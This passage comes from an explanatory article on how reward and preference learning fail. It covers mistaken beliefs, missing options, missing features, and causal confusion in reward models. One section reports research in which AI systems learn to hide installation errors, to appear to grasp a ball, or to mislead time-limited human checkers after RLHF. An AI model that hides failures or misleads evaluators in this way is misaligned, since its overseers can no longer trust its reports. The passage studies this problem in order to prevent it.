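
To calculate each action's probability, the learner works out what a person with reward function r would do if the world were as c represents it. The usual method assumes that c always matches the true world.

Rane and colleagues tested this in three simulated mazes, each with a pink goal and a yellow goal. The mazes contained square blocks that looked like solid obstacles, but some had light-blue notches that a person could walk through. Four simulated people walked through all three mazes. Two knew about the notches and two treated every block as solid. Within each pair, one preferred the pink goal and the other preferred the yellow goal.

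The difficult case was the person who preferred pink and didn't know about the notches. In one maze, this person could reach the pink goal by walking round the blocks. In the other two, the only way to reach pink was through notches, so the person went to yellow. The learner that inferred only the reward function confidently concluded that the person preferred yellow, which they had visited twice. The learner that also inferred the construal correctly concluded that they preferred pink. In the other three cases, both learners did about equally well.

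The joint learner succeeded because only one of its explanations fitted all three paths. Someone who preferred yellow would have gone to yellow in the first maze too, and someone who preferred pink and knew about the notches would have gone to pink every time. If the pink goal had been enclosed in all three mazes, a person who ignored the notches would have gone to yellow whichever colour they preferred, and the learner could not have inferred their preference from their paths. The method also assumed that the person's preference and construal stayed the same, and the only construal it had to consider was a simple one that the researchers had written in. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would clearly be insufficient in the real world, where people can overlook countless things.

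They also give an upper limit on the cost of ignoring construals, taken from a 2021 paper by Luca Viano and colleagues. It compares the policy of a learner that uses the person's construal with the policy of a learner that assumes the person sees the true world:

difference in total reward ≤ γ × R × D / (1 − γ)²

R is the size of the largest reward or penalty for a single step. D measures how wrong the construal is about the action it gets most wrong. It is the total, across all possible next states, of how far the construal's probability is from the true probability. D is 0 if the construal is correct and 2 if it is completely wrong about that action.

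This limit shows how large the difference could be, but there may be no difference at all. If Alice preferred fast food, both learners could infer her preference correctly and do equally well. The limit can also be too high to be informative. If γ is 0.9 and R is 1, any policy's total reward is between −10 and 10, so two policies can differ by at most 20. But Alice is completely wrong about what happens when she tries the unlocked door, so D is 2 and the formula allows a difference of 180. With these values of γ and R, the limit is informative only if D is below about 0.22. The mazes provide better evidence of the danger, because a learner inferred the wrong goal there.

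Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked whether each walker knew about the notches and preferred the pink goal. They had told participants that walkers always chose their preferred goal if they thought it was accessible, and that some might not be paying attention to the notches, so participants knew which false belief to look for. In the three easier cases, 98% or 99% of participants identified the right preference. Even with this hint, 70% did in the difficult case, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The correlation with participants' judgements was 0.97 for the joint learner and 0.76 for the reward-only learner, but each figure is based on only four cases.

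Later work tries to infer what a person tends to overlook. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models a driver who plans using a construal, a simplified picture of the scene that includes only some of the objects in it. The driver chooses objects by weighing how much each would improve the plan against the effort of keeping it in mind, but also has biases, such as a tendency to ignore ice. The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and tried to recover each driver's biases from 125 trips.

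The method estimated a bias about traffic cones well, but was less accurate for parked cars. Drivers lost 10 points for hitting a cone and 100 for hitting a parked car, so they usually paid attention to parked cars even if they were biased against doing so. The bias then had little effect on their driving, which made it hard for the learner to detect. The learner also knew the penalties in advance. If it had needed to infer them, it could have explained a driver running over cones as either not noticing the cones or not minding hitting them.

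### Wrong beliefs about what actions do

A person can see everything around them and still be wrong about what their actions will do. In another example from Steinhardt and Evans, someone takes a drug that is widely known to be ineffective. They may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want its side effects. Each explanation leads to a different conclusion about what they want.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, tried to learn users' beliefs from their behaviour. One simulated user moved around a 7-by-7 grid with a mistaken idea of the controls. The button this user thought meant "left" might move them down. The user planned well given these beliefs but kept going the wrong way. A standard learner that assumed the user understood the controls could not infer the reward function from these movements.

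To solve this, the researchers first recorded the user attempting tasks with known rewards. Since the user's goals were known, the learner could infer what the user thought each button did. It then used these beliefs to accurately infer the rewards in new tasks. A method that tried to learn the rewards and the beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. Reddy and colleagues connect this with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, since a false belief about the controls is part of the planner.

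The learner needs known rewards from more than one task to infer what the user believes the buttons do. In a single task, any button presses could be explained by a belief that every button leads straight to the target. With several targets, the same beliefs have to explain movements towards all of them, which rules out this explanation. The learner's estimates became more accurate as the number of tasks increased. Like one of Shah and colleagues' methods, this one needs training tasks with known goals. It also assumes that the user's beliefs don't change between tasks.

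Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a spacecraft game. They crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The learner found that their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. An assistance program used this slower version to infer where a player was trying to go, then chose the action that would take the spacecraft there in the real game. With this help, the players landed successfully on significantly more attempts and crashed less.

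This shows that the inferred beliefs were useful, but not that the players held them. Reddy and colleagues point out that people might know how a system works and still plan with a simpler model of it because using the full one takes too much effort. A player with slow reactions might also act as if the game were slower than it is. The assistance program could help in all these cases, but explaining the physics would help only a player who had misunderstood it.

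False beliefs also cause problems when people specify a reward function themselves. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives the example of a robot that can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe outcome and the other to an unsafe one, but the robot's supervisor has mixed them up. Any reward function that the supervisor considers correct therefore makes the robot press the unsafe switch. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that there may be no single "true" reward function that fits both the person's beliefs and the real world.

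The example depends on attaching the rewards to the switches, since the robot can't act after it reaches an outcome. A reward for the safe outcome would work in both cases. The robot would press a different switch from the one the supervisor expected, but it would produce the outcome the supervisor wanted. A learner can therefore avoid this error if it can tell which outcome the person intended. But if it only sees the supervisor press switches, it needs to know what the supervisor believes each one does.

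### Options the person didn't have

Inferring a person's goal also requires information about what else they could have done. Someone who has forgotten their password can't log in without resetting it. In Steinhardt and Evans's example, a learner that repeatedly observes these resets might infer that the person wants to keep resetting passwords.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan's *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches her eye. She doesn't notice a cheaper packet that contains more peanuts. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

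If a person does something that isn't on the learner's list of possible actions, this shows that the list is wrong. Freedman and colleagues studied cases where the person's behaviour doesn't reveal the error. In their simulations, a person demonstrated the best path available to them across a 20-by-20 grid with lava on some squares and a goal worth 2. The learner then inferred the person's reward function using a wrong list of the paths they could have demonstrated.

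The table shows the average regret over 24 tests for each type of error. Regret is the reward lost compared with using the correct list, so a negative number means the error happened to help. The best path is the best one on either list.

| Could the person take the best path? | Error in the learner's list | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options the person didn't have | −0.04 |
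| Yes | Both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options the person didn't have | 0.23 |
| No | Both | 2.06 |

Freedman and colleagues prove that some of these errors are harmless on average. When the person would choose the same path from either list, any reward lost by using the first list in place of the second equals the reward gained by making the opposite mistake. The expected regret is therefore zero if both mistakes are equally likely. A particular mistake can still do harm, and the mistakes may not cancel out if a programmer tends to make one more often than the other.

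The errors in the last row are much worse. Suppose the person can take only bad paths and chooses the least bad one. The learner's list leaves out the worse paths and includes better ones that the person couldn't take. The person's choice is the worst path on that list, so the learner may infer that they prefer long paths through lava. The largest regret in these tests was 24.7. The median was zero for every type of error, but a few disastrous cases raised the average.

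Freedman and colleagues take these results to suggest that programmers should include more options when in doubt. A person who had at least two options rejected one of them, and if the learner's list includes the rejected option, the person's choice won't be the worst on the list. But this reasoning doesn't apply to Alice's eight lunches when the street was closed, because she saw only one option and rejected nothing. If the learner's list included every restaurant, she would appear to choose the worse of two places on all eight days. The peanut buyer is in the same position. The learner needs evidence of which options a person considered, and Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot could check its list with the person.

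### Information missing from the record

Sometimes a person acts on information that the AI system doesn't have. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients who have low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the record leaves out blood pressure, the doctors appear to choose B three times as often as A for identical patients. A system can't tell from this record whether the less common choice was a mistake or a response to something unrecorded. If it treated every use of A as a mistake, it would give B to everyone, even though the doctors may have treated every patient correctly.

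Benac and colleagues say that someone who trusts the record might conclude that the doctors made mistakes, while someone who trusts the doctors might conclude that information is missing. They choose to trust the doctors, which is a normative assumption. Their method first fits one reward function to all the recorded decisions, then finds the smallest adjustments for each patient that would make the decisions look nearly optimal. The size of these adjustments indicates how much information may be missing, but not what it is.

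In simulated navigation tasks, the average adjustment was 1.2 when the record left out one yes-or-no fact that affected a person's route, and 2.7 when it left out two. The researchers also used intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure. Each hour, doctors could give fluids, a drug to raise blood pressure, both or neither. The researchers hid some of the recorded measurements from the learner and compared the results.

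| Information given to the learner | Decisions matched without adjustments | Decisions matched with adjustments | Average size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recorded measurements | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Time and measurements of little predictive value | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The adjustments were smaller when the learner had more useful information, and adding measurements of little value hardly changed them. This suggests their size reflects missing information. The higher accuracy is weaker evidence, because the learner fitted each patient's adjustments to the same decisions it was meant to match. With large enough adjustments, it could reproduce any sequence of decisions, including a series of mistakes.

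Even with all the recorded measurements, the learner needed adjustments averaging 5.63. The doctors may have noticed things at the bedside that nobody recorded, but they may also have disagreed or made mistakes. Recording more of what doctors see could show how much of the remaining variation is due to missing information. Until then, any conclusion about the doctors' goals depends on the learner's assumption about how reliable their judgement is.

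### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

When people judge an AI system's work, they judge what they believe it did. In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand trying to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from the camera's angle the hand seemed to be holding it. The system treated this as approval for putting the hand in front of the ball.

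*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In one example, an AI system can install software for a user who sees only a log, and it can hide the error messages if the installation fails. When the log doesn't mention the software, the user can't tell whether the system hid a failure or never tried to install it.

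Suppose a visible failure is worth −5 to the user, a hidden failure is worth −6 because it is harder to fix, and not trying is worth 0. If the user thinks there is a 10% chance that an empty log conceals a failure, they value the empty log at −0.6. The user therefore prefers it to a log with an error message, and the reward model learns to score hidden failures above visible ones. With these values, the user would prefer the error message only if they thought a hidden failure was more than 83% likely.

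Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In another example, the log normally contains no message when an installation succeeds. The user would rather not read a long log, but may take the missing message to mean that the system skipped the installation. If the user is suspicious enough, the system learns to produce a long log anyway. Lang and colleagues compare this with a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing the previous week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

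Lang and colleagues describe two faults that a policy can have compared with one that is best for the user. In deceptive inflation, the policy looks better because it makes people overestimate its work more. In overjustification, it makes people underestimate its work less but does worse for them as a result. The researchers prove that if standard training rejects a best policy and selects a worse one, the selected policy has at least one of these faults compared with the rejected one. The theorem assumes unlimited feedback and that the same events always look the same to the user.

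Experiments with real people suggest similar problems occur in practice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people limited time, such as 3 to 10 minutes, to check language models' work. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the models were no better at the tasks, but the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on a question-answering task and 18.3% on a programming task.

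If the learner knows what the user believes, it can do better by treating the feedback as a response to what the user thinks happened instead of what actually happened. But even perfect knowledge of the user's beliefs may not be enough. In the software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the system was set to hide errors. Suppose the user thinks the two settings are equally likely and values the log at 9. A successful installation could be worth 10 with the setting off and 8 with it on, or 0 with it off and 18 with it on. The user would give the same feedback in either case, but in the second case the system should always hide errors.

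Lang and colleagues tested belief-aware learning in four simulated settings, giving the learner the user's exact beliefs. Standard training did not find the best policy in any of them. The belief-aware method found it in three, although the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck because the feedback didn't fully determine the user's goal. They prove that when the feedback does determine the goal, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. When it doesn't, the learner needs more evidence. A user could occasionally inspect everything the system did, or ask the system about what the log leaves out, although the answers would help only if they were true.

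Nobody can realistically write down an evaluator's beliefs about every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, represent those beliefs as a list of features, such as whether the robot grasped the ball. If the evaluator approves of the robot's behaviour and the learner knows that the evaluator thought the robot's hand was holding the ball, the learner can treat the approval as a reward for grasping.

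Whether this removes the ambiguity depends on how varied the evaluator's beliefs are. Suppose an evaluator cares about whether the robot grasps the ball and whether it is gentle, but always assumes that a successful grasp was gentle. Her feedback reveals only the combined value of the two features. If the robot can also grasp the ball roughly, the learner doesn't know what that would be worth to her. Feedback on one grasp that she believes was rough would let the learner separate the two values. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs, taken together, cover all the mixtures of features that can really occur.

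A programmer can't list all the features an evaluator has in mind, but Lang and Forré show that an exact list isn't always necessary. A substitute model of the evaluator's beliefs is enough if it can represent every goal and pattern of feedback that the true model allows, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models, assuming a simple translation can turn these into the evaluator's features. They have not tested this, and it would not work for a concept that has no counterpart in the learner's world model.

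## Errors in the features from which the goal is built

A learner can correctly model how a person plans and what she believes, and still infer the wrong goal because it has no feature for what she cares about. If Alice wants quiet but her phone records only prices and distances, the learner will attribute her choices to a recorded feature that correlates with quiet, such as low prices, and give that feature too much weight.

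Least-squares regression, which fits a straight line through a set of points, shows how much weight moves from one feature to the other. Suppose Alice's score for each café equals its quietness, rated from 1 to 5. The learner sees her scores and each café's cheapness, also rated from 1 to 5, with 5 the cheapest.

| Cheapness | Quiet, cafés near home | Quiet, cafés in another city |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
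| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |

Near home, the best-fitting line rises by 0.8 points of quiet for each extra point of cheapness. Alice's true weights are 1 on quiet and 0 on cheapness, but the learner gives cheapness a weight of 0.8. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and for one available feature and one missing feature the formula is

learned weight = true weight on the available feature + (true weight on the missing feature × slope)

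The slope is how much the missing feature rises, on average, for each extra unit of the available one. For Alice, the learned weight is 0 + (1 × 0.8) = 0.8.

Near Alice's home, cheapness is a useful stand-in for quiet. It accounts for 64% of the variation in her scores, and the cheapest café is also the second quietest. In the other city, the slope is −0.5, so each extra point of cheapness means half a point less quiet on average, but the learner still adds 0.8 for it. A system with this goal will send her to the cheapest café, which scores 2 for quiet, although another café there scores 5.

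Scores for 500 more cafés near her home wouldn't correct the error if the relationship between price and quiet stayed the same. The error would disappear if price and quiet were uncorrelated, because the missing feature would then only add noise to the fit.

A missing feature can also reverse the sign of a weight the learner would otherwise get right. Suppose Alice has a weight of 0.3 on cheapness as well as 1 on quiet, and the learner observes her in the other city. It will infer a weight of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 on cheapness and conclude that she prefers expensive coffee.

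This exact formula no longer holds when the learner fits choices instead of scores, but a stand-in can take over the missing feature's weight in the same way. Any variation in quiet that price doesn't predict will also look like random error in Alice's choices, so the learner will think she is less consistent than she is.

### A push that taught a robot the wrong thing

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives an early demonstration of this problem. A robot arm is carrying a cup near a person, who pushes the arm because she wants it to stay farther away from her. The robot has no feature for its distance from people, but it has one for its distance from the table. Her push also changes that distance, so the robot learns to stay close to the table.

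The standard way to learn from such a push is to work out how it would change the arm's planned path, then compare the features of the two paths:

new weights = old weights − α × (features of the pushed path − features of the planned path)

The weights here are penalties, and α sets the size of each update. If the push lowers the arm, the height feature falls, so the penalty on height rises and the robot plans lower paths from then on. The rule treats every change in a known feature as intended.

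A learner that assigns probabilities to many possible goals can make the same mistake. Bayes' rule only compares these goals with one another, so one can become highly probable even if they all explain the push badly. Bobu and colleagues wanted the robot to check whether any of its possible goals explained what the person did.

Their test relies on people not wanting to push harder than necessary. The robot calculates the weakest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, then compares it with the actual push:

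β̂ = k / [2 × (‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)]

Here u is the actual push, u\* is the weakest push with the same effect on the known features, ‖u‖² is the square of a push's strength, and k is the number of separate directions a push can have.

A simplified arm moves only sideways and up or down, so k is 2. The woman pushes it 3 units sideways, away from her, and 1 unit down. If height is the robot's only feature, a push of 1 unit down would have had the same effect on it. The squared strengths of the two pushes are 10 and 1, so β̂ is 2/(2 × 9), or about 0.11. Someone who really wanted the arm lower might push it 1 unit down and accidentally 0.3 units sideways. The squared strengths would then be 1.09 and 1, and β̂ would be about 11, a hundred times higher.

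As in the Boltzmann formula, a low β̂ means that the behaviour looks random. The woman's push was deliberate, but it looks random to a robot that can only represent goals about height. The robot converts β̂ into a probability that the push concerned a feature it knows, and changes its weights less when this probability is low. If it is certain that the push concerned something else, it does not change them at all.

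To find out what values of β̂ to expect, the researchers asked 12 people to correct a particular aspect of the arm's movement: its distance from the table, its distance from them or the angle of the cup. They then ran the method on the recorded pushes with different features available to the robot. β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had the feature that the person was correcting. When the robot lacked that feature, the pushes still changed the known features noticeably, so the robot would have learned something false from them under the standard rule.

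In a user study, 12 participants corrected the arm as it learned. When their corrections concerned a feature the robot lacked, its path ended up significantly closer to the desired one with the new method than with the standard rule (p = 0.001). When the robot had the relevant feature, the researchers found no significant difference between the two, so the new method's greater caution did no detectable harm.

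Participants also reported less unwanted learning with the new method, but they did not report that the robot understood them better or did the task more the way they wanted. This is unsurprising, because the method only prevents the robot from learning something false. A robot that ignores the woman's push will keep its correct height above the table, but it will still come too close to her on the next trip.

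### When the wrong feature fits well

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to demonstrations. The robot calculates how well different combinations of feature weights and β explain a path that a person has shown it. As with Alice's lunches, doubling the weights and halving β gives the same predictions, so the researchers fixed the overall size of the weights to make values of β comparable. If every set of weights fits best with a low β, the robot can stop and ask for clarification, or disregard the demonstration.

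Twelve people guided a robot arm holding a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. The robot had no feature for distance from a person's body. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, the robot spread its probability over all the weights and assigned them low values of β, as the method was designed to do.

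The researchers then repeated the second task with the person in a different starting position. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body now also avoided the laptop. From one such path, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Distance from the laptop stood in for distance from the body, just as cheapness stood in for quiet, and the test did not detect the error because the path was a good way of avoiding a laptop. Other people chose paths without regard to the laptop, and the robot had low confidence in what it inferred from these. When it combined all 12 demonstrations, its confidence stayed fairly low, although it favoured the laptop explanation.

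A learner can detect a missing feature only when the person's behaviour makes little sense for any goal the learner can represent. Suppose Alice walks past a café to reach a bakery that is farther away and more expensive. Nobody who cared only about low prices and short walks would do that, so a learner restricted to such goals has evidence that it is missing something. A learner that can also represent enjoyment of walking has no such evidence, because it can infer that Alice likes a long walk.

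Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that this limitation gets worse as the learner can represent more goals. Each thing a person does may then fit some goal, even if no single goal fits everything. To detect that no single goal fits, the learner needs a lot of varied behaviour, such as Alice's choices in places where the quiet cafés are not a long walk away.

β can also be low when the robot has the right feature but defines it differently from people. In another test, people had to keep the cup close to the table. The robot's feature for this added up the cup's distance from the table at every point along the path, so the best possible path brought the cup down to the table immediately and kept it there. Most people lowered the cup gradually because that felt more natural, and the robot treated the difference as clumsiness. It couldn't infer with confidence what a person wanted from a single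 demonstration of this kind, but all 12 together were enough to identify the right feature.

### Why more data and larger networks are not a cheap solution

Programmers could give the learner everything its sensors record and let a neural network find what matters, instead of choosing features by hand. A microphone in each café would record how quiet it is, along with thousands of other things. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a review of more than 100 papers on how robots represent their tasks, argues that this approach moves the difficulty elsewhere.

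They call the features a person uses to judge a task the person's representation, φ_H, and the robot's features its representation, φ_R. The two observe the same situation through different senses, which gives them observations o_H and o_R. The review defines how well the representations match as

alignment = −min over F of Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ × (number of robot features)

F is a table of multipliers used to approximate the person's features as weighted sums of the robot's features. The formula uses the table that gives the smallest total squared error over all situations, and subtracts that error from the robot's score. The last term subtracts a penalty λ for each feature the robot has, because unnecessary features give a learner more chances to mistake coincidences for real patterns.

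Suppose Alice's representation contains only quiet and the learner's contains only cheapness. For the five cafés near her home, the best multiplier is about 0.96, and the squared errors total 3.9, or 0.8 per café. When the five cafés in the other city are included, the best multiplier is 0.85 and the squared errors average 3.1 per café. Cheapness therefore looks like an adequate stand-in for quiet only when the calculation is limited to the cafés near Alice's home.

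The formula allows only weighted sums because the person's features should be easy to recover. A network could in principle compute quiet from a raw sound recording, but the function would be complicated, and someone would have to provide enough examples for the network to learn it. Bobu and colleagues report that systems learning directly from raw observations can need thousands of demonstrations per task to work well across a wide range of conditions. With fewer examples, the network may rely on something that happened to be present in them, such as the colour of the café's walls.

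The definition describes what a good representation would be but doesn't provide a way to find one. Nobody can observe Alice's representation, φ_H, directly, and searching through all possible robot representations is intractable. Each kind of robot representation is a shortcut around these problems, and according to the review, each has a drawback.

One shortcut is to train a network on another task first, such as compressing and reconstructing images, and use the features it develops. These features may not correspond to anything a person cares about. A network can reconstruct a picture of a café accurately without separating quiet cafés from noisy ones. The designer has to think of a training task that produces the right features, and Bobu and colleagues remark that "we now trade hand-crafting features for hand-crafting proxy tasks." People can also teach the robot individual features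 directly, which gives better results but takes more of their time.

The review found only a few studies that measured alignment. In one, features that people had taught a robot one at a time had a third of the error of raw observations, but this advantage disappeared when the learned features were noisy. In another, features learned with human data were up to 60% better aligned than raw observations. Features learned without human supervision sometimes did significantly worse than using no special features. These results support the argument that human teaching helps, but they come from a small number of robot tasks, and some are from Bobu's own earlier work.

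The argument also depends on data being hard to collect, which may change as robotics researchers look for easier sources, such as YouTube videos of people. Bobu and colleagues respond that such data may not represent the particular person the robot will serve. From millions of videos, a robot might learn that people generally keep coffee away from laptops, but not that one person minds having a robot arm near her face.

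### Robots that ask about features

A feature can also be available to the robot but poorly taught. *Robots That Know What to Ask* describes someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee across a cluttered table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so its distance from a laptop varies between demonstrations. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy with the cup to think about it. The robot models each feature's influence on her behaviour as the weight she gives the feature multiplied by her attention to it, so when her attention is near zero, any weight fits the demonstrations about equally well.

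The robot looks for features that vary more across the demonstrations than they would if the person had paid attention to them. To judge how much variation is normal, it uses simulated demonstrations in which each feature either did or didn't affect behaviour. It then names any such feature, for example by saying that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. This method could miss a feature that hardly varied only because the scene never changed, since the low variation would make the feature look well taught.

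Twelve participants taught a real robot arm under three conditions. The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations improved the robot's learned goal, as a share of the gap between the best and worst available paths.

| What the robot did before the new demonstrations | Average change |
|---|---|
| Named the feature it was uncertain about | +0.021 |
| Showed what it had learned so far | −0.016 |
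| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |

Naming the feature was significantly better than the alternatives, but the effect was small. Most of the effect came from the robot then assigning a high β to the named feature and a low β to the others. Without this adjustment, the average change after an explanation was −0.017, no better than in the other conditions. When the researchers made the same adjustment in all three conditions, the results no longer differed significantly.

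The adjustment is easier to justify after an explanation, because the robot has told people which feature to concentrate on. Participants reported that they mostly emphasised that feature. When they had only watched the robot, they often misidentified what it had failed to learn. But the explanation didn't significantly reduce their workload, and only five of the 12 preferred it, while another five preferred to watch the robot first. The researchers ensured that the robot always named the right feature, so the study didn't test how well the robot could find it.

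In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the same team (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaced the extra demonstrations with questions. The robot shows people two paths and asks which they prefer. Before asking, it sorts its features by how well the earlier demonstrations taught them. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the poorly taught ones and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then chooses the question whose answer should reduce its uncertainty the most, which is usually a choice between two paths that differ in the poorly taught features.

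In simulations of a robot arm carrying a utensil or a cup, this method outperformed standard question-asking by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of poorly taught features. The largest advantage, 30.8%, came after four questions when the robot had learned too little about both its distance from a person and whether it was pointing the utensil at them. The method did worse when it wrongly classified a well-taught feature as poorly taught, because it discarded correct information and had to relearn it.

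In a study with 12 people, both the sorted features and an explanation of what to focus on significantly improved the learned goal, and each helped more when combined with the other. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced participants' workload. But the researchers gave the robot the correct classification of every feature. The benefit would be smaller if the robot sometimes misclassified features, as it did in the simulations.

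Focusing people on one feature also limits what the robot can learn from their answers. Someone who judges two paths only by their distance from a laptop doesn't show how much that distance matters compared with keeping the cup upright. In simulations with a single poorly taught feature, the explained questions helped at first, but the results got worse as the robot asked more of them. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's focus as the robot becomes more certain, but they haven't tested when or how to do so.

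With both methods, the robot can ask only about features already on its list. If quiet isn't on the list, Alice's phone will never ask about it. The earlier method for robot pushes can reveal that something is missing but can't identify it. A robot could combine the two approaches by asking an open question whenever it can't explain someone's behaviour, but it would still need to turn the answer into a feature it can measure.

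A language model could suggest more features for the list, but *Robots That Know What to Ask* used one to shorten the list in its simulations. The researchers told GPT-5.2 to keep a feature only if ordinary people would think that ignoring it often causes obvious problems, and to drop it when in doubt. This worked well for excluding the fork and the apple from a task about carrying coffee. But a filter based on what typical people want could also exclude an unusual preference, which a system can learn only from the person who has it.

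### Reward models that learn their own features

The reward models behind chatbots take the whole text of an answer as input and learn internal features that help predict which answer people preferred, rather than using a list of features. Quality and length both affect the text, so the input reflects both, whereas Alice's records left out quiet. But the comparisons may not show whether people preferred an answer for its quality or its length.

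Suppose that in every comparison, one answer is both more accurate and longer than the other, and annotators prefer it 75% of the time. If the answers differ by one unit of accuracy and one unit of length, the Bradley–Terry rule requires only that

(weight on accuracy) + (weight on length) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10

If accuracy and length are perfectly correlated in the comparisons used to train a reward model, the model can put all of the weight on accuracy, all of it on length, or divide it between them in any proportion, and its predictions on those comparisons will be identical. Testing it on more comparisons from the same source won't reveal which weighting it learned.

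The training method therefore determines how the weight is divided between length and accuracy. Many methods favour small weights, which in this example gives 0.55 to each feature. The model then scores a short, accurate answer and a long, inaccurate one equally. The result is worse if length is more prominent in the network's internal features. Suppose the answers differ by three units of length and one of accuracy. The smallest weights that fit are about 0.33 on length and 0.11 on accuracy, so length contributes 0.99 of the 1.10. If the long answer is instead the inaccurate one, with differences of the same size, the model predicts that people will prefer it 71% of the time.

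Length is easy to compute from a text, while checking accuracy may require specialist knowledge, so a network could plausibly come to use length as a stand-in for accuracy. It could use a confident tone or neat formatting in the same way. Annotators' limitations can add to the problem. If they choose the more accurate answer in 90% of comparisons and the longer one in 95%, length predicts their choices better than accuracy does, even if they were trying to judge only accuracy. A chatbot trained to obtain high scores from this network may then learn to write longer answers.

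Researchers call this error causal confusion, because the model mistakes something that merely accompanies the preferred option for the reason people preferred it. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) credits Tien and colleagues (2023) with showing that reward models often rely on such accompanying features. Hwang and colleagues give the example of a person teaching a robot to pick up a box large enough for toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large one. A model that learned to prefer red makes no mistakes in training, but it chooses the wrong box when the large one is blue.

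Hwang and colleagues add a short reason to each comparison, such as "because it picks up the large box". A language model turns the reason into a list of numbers that represents a direction. They train a second network to turn each clip of the robot into a list of the same length. They then split the clip's list into a part along the reason's direction and a part perpendicular to it, and each part contributes separately to the reward.

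For example, suppose each list contains only two numbers, size and redness, which count equally towards the reward. The clip with the large red box is (3, 2) and the clip with the small blue box is (1, 0). The stated reason is size, which accounts for 3 of the large box's reward and 1 of the small box's, leaving 2 and 0. Under standard training, any difference in total reward is acceptable if it matches the person's choice. The stricter version of the new method also adds a penalty equal to the squared difference in the remainder, here (2 − 0)² = 4, so the network learns to give both boxes the same score on everything except size. A looser version lets the remainder differ, but encourages a larger difference in the part the reason explains. Hwang and colleagues recommend the looser version when people have many different reasons for their choices.

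They tested the method on simulated robot tasks, including one in which colour and size always went together during training and the colours were swapped afterwards. When conditions changed in this way, the learned rewards were up to 1.5 times as accurate as those of the comparison methods. Robots trained with the rewards performed up to twice as well in new tasks, though typical improvements on both measures were smaller.

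Giving reasons doesn't remove the ambiguity on its own. If every large box in the data is red, the network that represents the clips could encode redness in place of size and still meet every training requirement, including the penalty. To rule this out, the learner needs comparisons, perhaps from other tasks, where people give the same reason but colour and size don't go together. The method also assumes that people know why they chose something and say so truthfully. Someone who chose an answer because it sounded confident may say they chose it because it was more accurate, and the learner would then wrongly treat accuracy as the cause of the choice.

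Hwang and colleagues discuss the alternative of asking people which features matter and which option is better on each one. This gives the learner more direct information, but someone has to design the list of features in advance, so the problem of missing features returns.

Developers can also collect comparisons that separate the features they are worried about. In the example with accuracy and length, suppose they add comparisons between answers of equal length, and annotators prefer the more accurate one 75% of the time. Accuracy must then have a weight of 1.10, which leaves a weight of zero for length. Developers can only do this if they already suspect that length is a problem, and the new comparisons wouldn't correct a reliance on confident tone if the more accurate answers also sounded more confident.

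Developers also have to decide whether the length of an answer should affect its reward. Someone asking for the time of the next train probably wants a short answer, but a patient asking about a diagnosis may prefer a longer one because it explains more. If developers remove the effect of length altogether, the reward model's scores will not accurately reflect what that patient wants.

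## Goals that refer to the person's own picture of the world

Suppose Alice hopes that an old school friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily somewhere. Her choices don't affect him, so they can't show how much she cares. She may never find out how he is. Even so, her goal is for him to be happy, not for her to believe he is.

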